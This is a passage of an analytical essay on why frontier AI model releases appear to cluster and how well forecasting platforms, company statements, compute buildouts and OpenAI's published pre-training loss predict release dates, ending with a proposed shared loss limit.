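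Another Google model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was late and was not part of the cluster. According to *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026), it was still listed as coming soon when 3.8 Flash appeared, and Google had discarded internal candidates because they didn't improve enough on Flash. The cluster did include one model that had just been released after a delay.

### Choosing the window and counting updates

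Anyone who chooses the time window after seeing the release dates can easily find a cluster. The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026), published on September 8, reported that four frontier labs had shipped major models in 72 hours. That count is correct if it includes Astra's limited release. But nobody had chosen the 72-hour window in advance, and a fifth launch a day later would presumably have widened the reported window to 96 hours.

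The three releases in the November 2025 cluster fall in three successive calendar weeks, so the weekly test does not detect the cluster, but a flexible 12-day window includes all three. The longer window also includes more coincidences. At observed release rates, three or more of the five developers would release models within the same 12-day window by chance about two and a half times a year, compared with once a year for a calendar week.

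Two clusters missing from the familiar five are at least as striking. On February 17, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 and xAI released Grok 4.20, and Google followed with Gemini 3.1 Pro two days later. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reports that OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-5.6 on July 9. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 the same day, and Epoch dates Grok 4.5 to the day before. An explanation of why developers launch together should also cover these weeks and the many weeks in which only one of them launched anything.

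Developers can release minor updates frequently without much new infrastructure. Google's four Flash releases in 106 days made it look like one of the fastest developers, even though its flagship model was missing. People cited by Shao said that Flash models take less computing capacity to modify, so several teams can test different approaches at once. Google also said that AI agents had helped refine Gemini 3.8 Flash by repeatedly evaluating and improving the models.

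Releases look less clustered when counting only those that set a new record on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Eight did so from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026, with 23 to 61 days between consecutive records. GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 both came out on February 5, but only GPT-5.3-Codex set a record.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

Epoch finds that the record score of reasoning models has risen at a nearly constant rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a developer's best internal model improved at that rate and the company released a version every six months, the public would see no improvement for six months, then a 7-point jump. If three companies made such jumps in the same week, the whole industry would seem to have advanced suddenly, even though none of their internal models had improved unusually fast that week.

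The work behind the jump can begin much earlier. 9to5Google's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, ‘the world’s most intelligent and aligned model’* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model combined "years of research and big bets". Construction in Abilene had begun 27 months before the launch. Most users saw the results of all that spending at once, when the new model appeared in a menu.

Small improvements can also have sudden effects on what people can do with a model. Suppose a coding job has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 22% of such jobs, while one that gets 99% right finishes 61%:

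**0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22**

**0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61**

In January 2026, Willison, an experienced programmer, described incremental progress that seemed to have crossed an "invisible capability line" beyond which many harder coding problems became possible. He placed the change in November and named GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, so even a careful observer can remember two releases as closer together than they were.

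### Telling chip cycles from strategic timing

Launch dates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. It would help most to also know when each model was ready, meaning that the developer had finished training it and testing it for safety, and had enough chips to serve it.

| What to measure | If shared chips cause clusters | If rivals time their launches |
|---|---|---|
| Dates when models are ready | Close together | Spread out |
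| Wait between readiness and launch | Unrelated to rivals' launches | Longer or shorter when a rival is about to launch |
| Type of release | Mostly new base models | Any, including small updates |
| Width of the cluster | Months | Hours or days |
| Developers using other chips | Stay out of the cluster | Join it |

To test the chip explanation, researchers would also need to know when each developer first had enough units of a new chip working together, and which site and chip it used for each model. So far, OpenAI has disclosed some of this for Abilene.

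The best evidence on strategic timing would be a launch date that a company wrote down before it learned of a rival's plans, along with any later change and the reason for it. Launch partners such as cloud providers probably have some of these dates, because they have to prepare a model before they can sell it. Exact launch times would also help. An announcement that follows a rival's by 20 minutes is more suspicious than one that merely shares its date, unless the company always launches at that hour.

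Developers have to notify European regulators of large training runs, so those regulators may be able to check part of the chip explanation before anyone else. If several developers that had just received the same chips sent their notifications within a few weeks of each other, but released their models months apart, chip deliveries would be determining when training started but not when the models were released.

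## Forecasting release dates

In November 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected GPT-6 around spring 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, at least six months earlier. Forecasts made in the last few weeks before a release have usually been much closer, because by then the model is trained and news of it has leaked. Forecasters have four main kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Product name | Date | Training scale | Capability |
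|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past intervals between releases | No | Within about a month for updates | No | Yes, while the trend holds |
| Data center construction | No | Within several months at best | Upper limit | Indirectly |
| Forecasting platforms and markets | If the question asks | Within days or weeks, close to release | Rarely | If someone runs the test |
| Company statements and leaks | Often | Good once training is over | Sometimes | Sometimes |

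### Past intervals

From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, the gaps between OpenAI's numbered versions were about 14, 4, 8, 4, 7 and 11 weeks. The average gap was 56 days, and Astra's limited release came 56 days after GPT-5.6, on September 3.

That was mostly luck, because the intervals varied widely and the calculation ignored the security hold on Astra. The same method would have predicted GPT-5.6 for June 14, which was 25 days too early. It also did not indicate that the next version would come from OpenAI's largest training run yet.

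Intervals between whole generations are a worse basis for forecasts. GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4. Adding the average interval to GPT-5's release date gives March 2028 for GPT-6, which is a year and a half too late. Developers choose generation names partly for marketing, so there is little reason to expect new generations at regular intervals.

Capability has risen more steadily. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025 and GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August. Extending a straight line through those two points gives 158.7 for March 5, 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 158.6. But a line from o3 to GPT-5 gives only 155.5, so the forecast depends heavily on the starting point. The rate of improvement can also change. Epoch AI found that it increased around the time reasoning models arrived, although one of its four measures,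 based on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

### Forecasting platforms and markets

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction. Polymarket is a betting market where a contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%.

Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023) had 1,229 forecasters, and its *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (lbiii, 2024) had 113. Copies of both pages also include forecasts for GPT-6, because Metaculus shows related questions on the same page. Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) survives in an unofficial copy from about August 14, 2026.

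| Question | Forecast made | Median forecast | Outcome | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 announced | Last before the outcome | Aug 14, 2025 | Aug 7, 2025 | 7 days late | Metaculus |
| GPT-5 public | Last before the outcome | Aug 12, 2025 | Aug 7, 2025 | 5 days late | Metaculus |
| GPT-6 | Mid-Sep 2025 | May 6, 2027 | Sep 8, 2026 | 8 months late | H559 |
| GPT-6 | Late Oct 2025 | Mar 9, 2027 | Sep 8, 2026 | 6 months late | lbiii |
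| GPT-6 | Early to mid-Nov 2025 | May 27, 2027 | Sep 8, 2026 | Almost 9 months late | H559 |
| GPT-6 | About Nov 21, 2025 | Mar 19, 2027 | Sep 8, 2026 | 6 months late | H559 |
| Astra | About Aug 14, 2026 | About Sep 19, 2026 | Sep 8, 2026 | 11 days late | Polymarket |

For GPT-6, the forecast outcome is the first firm date for general availability. Polymarket's median is interpolated between its prices for September 15 (40%) and September 30 (78%).

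The GPT-5 forecasts look excellent, but they were the last ones made before the answer was known. They also seem to include some outdated predictions, since the first forecast still put a quarter of its probability on dates up to July 30, which had already passed when OpenAI announced the model. Metaculus gave the community a baseline score of only 7.0 on that question, where treating every date as equally likely would score zero. The score is an average over the two and a half years the question was open, so for most of that time the community probably did little better than zero.

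All four GPT-6 forecasts gave less than a 25% chance of a release by September 8. They count as roughly one miss rather than four because they came from mostly the same group of 15 to 18 people. The group was far smaller than the one for GPT-5, and forecasters had little information ten months before the launch.

News close to a release can move prediction market odds quickly. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reported that the odds of GPT-5.5 coming out by April 23 rose from 64% to 93% within a week, after a leak from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The model came out on April 23.

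High prices in prediction markets can still be wrong. *GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?* shows a Polymarket price of 93.5%, but OpenAI didn't launch the model until July 9. The page is a poor source, however, because it marks the market as settled on June 10, before OpenAI had announced GPT-5.6.

### Names and limited access

A forecaster can be right about when a model will be ready and still score badly because of its name. In mid-August 2026, traders put a 40% chance on "Astra" coming out by September 15. Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?*, a page that tracks Polymarket prices, showed 21% for "GPT-6" by the same date. If anything called GPT-6 was going to be Astra, traders thought there was only about an even chance that OpenAI would use the name:

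**0.21 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 0.53**

OpenAI reportedly hadn't decided on a name at the start of that month. The GPT-6 market also had only about $11 of trading in a day, so its price is weak evidence of what informed people thought.

The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better. The Astra forecast scores 0.36 and the GPT-6 forecast scores 0.62. If OpenAI had named the same model GPT-5.7, the GPT-6 forecast would have scored 0.04, although nobody would have understood the technology any better.

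Something similar probably happened in April. Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?* recorded a price of 57% on April 25, down about 20 points in the week when OpenAI released its new base model as GPT-5.5. The page lists June 30 as the expiry date, so the price may refer to that deadline instead. In early August, an automated log on a copy of Polymarket's GPT-6 market recorded a drop of more than 50 points for a release by August 31. The log links such drops to both the undecided name and the security hold, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

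Some resolution rules are meant to depend on more than a model's name. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* would have counted a differently named successor to GPT-4, but not an update such as GPT-4.5. Mantic's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5* required OpenAI to make clear that the released model was the one people had been expecting.

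Rules about access matter most when a deadline falls within a limited release, such as the one for Astra that began on September 3. Polymarket doesn't count a closed beta or private access as a release, so a bet that Astra would be released by September 3 would lose. It would win under a rule that counted limited access. A bet with a September 15 deadline would have the same result under either rule. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26 and launched it on July 9, so the result of a bet with a June 30 deadline would also depend on the access rule.

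Questions about capability don't rely on product names, but someone has to test models to resolve them. dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users when a model would improve on GPT-4's factual accuracy. The final median was November 16, 2024, but the correct date was May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o. Metaculus didn't resolve the question until August, so forecasters were still predicting the date after it had passed.

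### Company statements and leaks

A developer knows far more about its schedule than outsiders do, but its statements about release dates may be optimistic or meant to impress investors. Their reliability depends heavily on how far along the model's development is.

| Statement | Stage at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 by December 2024 | Before the end of pre-training | Seven weeks late |
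| Grok 5 by the end of 2025 | Before training, or early in it | Still unreleased in December 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 "in a few weeks" (reported Mar 24, 2026) | Pre-training finished | Released after 30 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 | In internal use | Never released |
| Gemini 4 close to release (Sep 23, 2026) | Post-training | Limited release after 7 days |
| Astra for paying users in the "coming days" | Limited release | Began the next day |

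Statements about release dates made after pre-training were mostly accurate to within weeks, but they can still be wrong. With Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google had a working model and decided that it wasn't good enough to release. Vague statements can be accurate over longer periods. In August 2025, Altman said that the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 would be shorter than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It was 13 months, compared with 29. Metaculus forecasters may have given his statement too little weight.

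### Nesov's forecasts from chips and gigawatts

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, estimates what models developers could train with the chips and power they will have. These forecasts mostly concern scale, so an unexpected product name has little effect on their accuracy.

| Forecast | Made | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| One-gigawatt campuses for single AI companies, such as Abilene, finished in 2026 | About Aug 2025 | Right |
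| Models trained on those campuses appear through 2027 | About Aug 2025 | Too early to score |
| One-gigawatt systems train models with 250 times GPT-4's compute in 2026–2027 | Undated | Possible, but no confirmed model |
| GPT-5.6 reuses GPT-5.5's base with more reinforcement learning | Late Apr 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI's next, bigger base model is only slightly stronger than the version before it | Late Apr 2026 | Probably wrong |
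| Two-gigawatt systems train models with 900 times GPT-4's compute in 2028–2030 | Undated | Too early to score |

The first forecast was accurate, as Abilene, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 all reached a gigawatt of facility power in 2026. However, it is easier to forecast the progress of a building already under construction than a model's release date.

The figure of 250 is also consistent with the site's capacity. With 8-bit arithmetic and 35% utilization, a 90-day run on all eight Abilene buildings would use about 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 250 times the estimate for GPT-4. Astra's run used more than 100,000 chips, roughly a quarter of the number in the finished campus, so it probably used much less compute than that.

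In April, Nesov argued that OpenAI releases each new base model with just enough reinforcement learning to beat its predecessor, then strengthens it in later versions. Users would therefore see few big jumps. But Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.5 on the hardest FrontierMath problems. GPT-5.6 came between them and may account for some of the gain, but OpenAI didn't have to stop and build new security measures for it, as it did for Astra.

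Nesov was also almost certain that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same base model as GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's loss record as showing that pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3, which counts against Nesov's view. Nesov later conceded that OpenAI might have refreshed the base model with newer data, which could explain some of the difference.

Nesov expects growth to slow after 2028 because of cost, not the lengthening lead times in Epoch's 2025 forecast. Nesov estimates that a five-gigawatt campus would need about $140 billion for computing equipment and another $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power.

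### A forecast for Google's Goodnight site

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Google's Goodnight campus would have 2.0 million H100-equivalents on October 1, 2027. GPT-5.5 and Astra came out about 7 and 11 months after the first building at Abilene began operating. Applying the same intervals to Goodnight gives:

**October 2027 + 7 months = May 2028**

**October 2027 + 11 months = September 2028**

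A 90-day run on the whole site would use about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 500 times GPT-4's estimated compute. The forecast covers when a model trained with up to that much compute might appear, but not what Google would call it or how good it would be.

The calculation has an obvious weakness. Abilene's intervals start when the site had 127,000 H100-equivalents, while the Goodnight date is for about 16 times as much. Matching the two sites by capacity gives much earlier dates:

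| Goodnight capacity (H100-equivalents) | Date | Closest Abilene milestone | Implied release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | Jun 2026 | First building | Jan to May 2027 |
| 250,000 | Aug 2026 (projected) | Second building | Dec 2026 to Apr 2027 |
| 2,000,000 | Oct 2027 (projected) | None | May to Sep 2028 |

The earlier dates would apply to a model trained on the first part of Goodnight, and only the last row is for a model that needs the whole site. Google can release other models in the meantime, as it did with Gemini 4.

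Two models are also very little evidence. If a third interval came from the same distribution as the first two, it would fall between them only a third of the time. The two intervals aren't independent either, because both models came from one developer at one site and shared some chips. The developer may have pre-trained GPT-5.5 elsewhere, in which case its 7-month interval doesn't measure the time from a working building to a finished model.

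Other sites give a wider range. xAI released Grok 3 five and a half months after the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 began working, but it still hadn't released Grok 5 more than 13 months after the first cluster at Colossus 2 began working. Those intervals would put the release of Goodnight's model anywhere from March 2028 to after November 2028. Counting only sites that have already produced a model leaves out the slowest cases.

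Late delivery of turbines or chips would push the forecast date back, as would disappointing test results like those that sank Gemini 3.5 Pro. A security hold could add weeks. Google might also use Goodnight mainly to serve users or cloud customers, and never train a new model there. But Google has trained models across several data centers before, and could start a large run sooner by linking part of Goodnight to other campuses. Better training methods could also bring the date forward, and OpenAI's latest data suggest that their effect may be large.

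### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's pre-training loss because the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to justify showing competitors where the company stood. The loss is measured in log-perplexity, which Raschka explains is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each correct next token. A lower number means better predictions.

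overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| 0.76 | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 47% |
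| 0.68–0.70 | Further transformative capabilities expected | 50–51% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take:

**(0.76 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.38 years**

That is less than five months, and reaching 0.68 would take about six. At the old rate, the same improvements would take 2.7 to 3.6 years. The choice of trend line therefore affects this forecast far more than a one-quarter delay in opening a data center.

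The new trend covers less than a year and only a few models. OpenAI measured them on at most 13 dates, using a small set of its own code. Mowshowitz reports, but doubts, the researcher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the scores may not be fully comparable if OpenAI didn't correct for the change.

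Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problems and applied the research and computing capacity it had accumulated in the meantime. OpenAI can use that backlog only once. Pachocki is more optimistic and thinks a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027.

Loss alone also isn't enough to predict when a finished product will have particular abilities. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar loss, according to Mowshowitz, but they came out 14 months apart and had very different post-training. OpenAI notes that step-by-step reasoning helps with hard problems but doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

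### Better methods on existing chips

A new method that trains an equally good model with half the compute affects the model's release date as much as doubling the size of the cluster, without new land or turbines. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the pace of such improvements, which imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly threefold a year.

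Google's Ohio campuses had about 517,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026. At that rate, they could match what the full Goodnight site could have done with mid-2026 methods after:

**log(2,000,000 ÷ 517,000) ÷ log(3) ≈ 1.2 years**

That is about September 2027, a month before Goodnight is due to reach that capacity. Google could then train the model without Goodnight if the Ohio chips were free. Goodnight would still be useful, because Google could apply the better methods there to train an even stronger model.

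The answer depends heavily on the rate of improvement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times a year. At that pace, the Ohio campuses would catch up around August 2028. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute in a frontier run, and left out secret methods, so they may understate what the leading developers have achieved.

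A shared limit on loss could change these forecasts. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below certain loss levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports a simple version but warns that developers could game the measure. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and is open to shared measures, but notes that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning.

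A limit would delay the next base model, but perhaps not the next release. Lorica reports that Anthropic expects developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning and use the wait to find better training methods. They could keep releasing stronger versions of the old base model, then start training the next one with the better methods when the limit was lifted.
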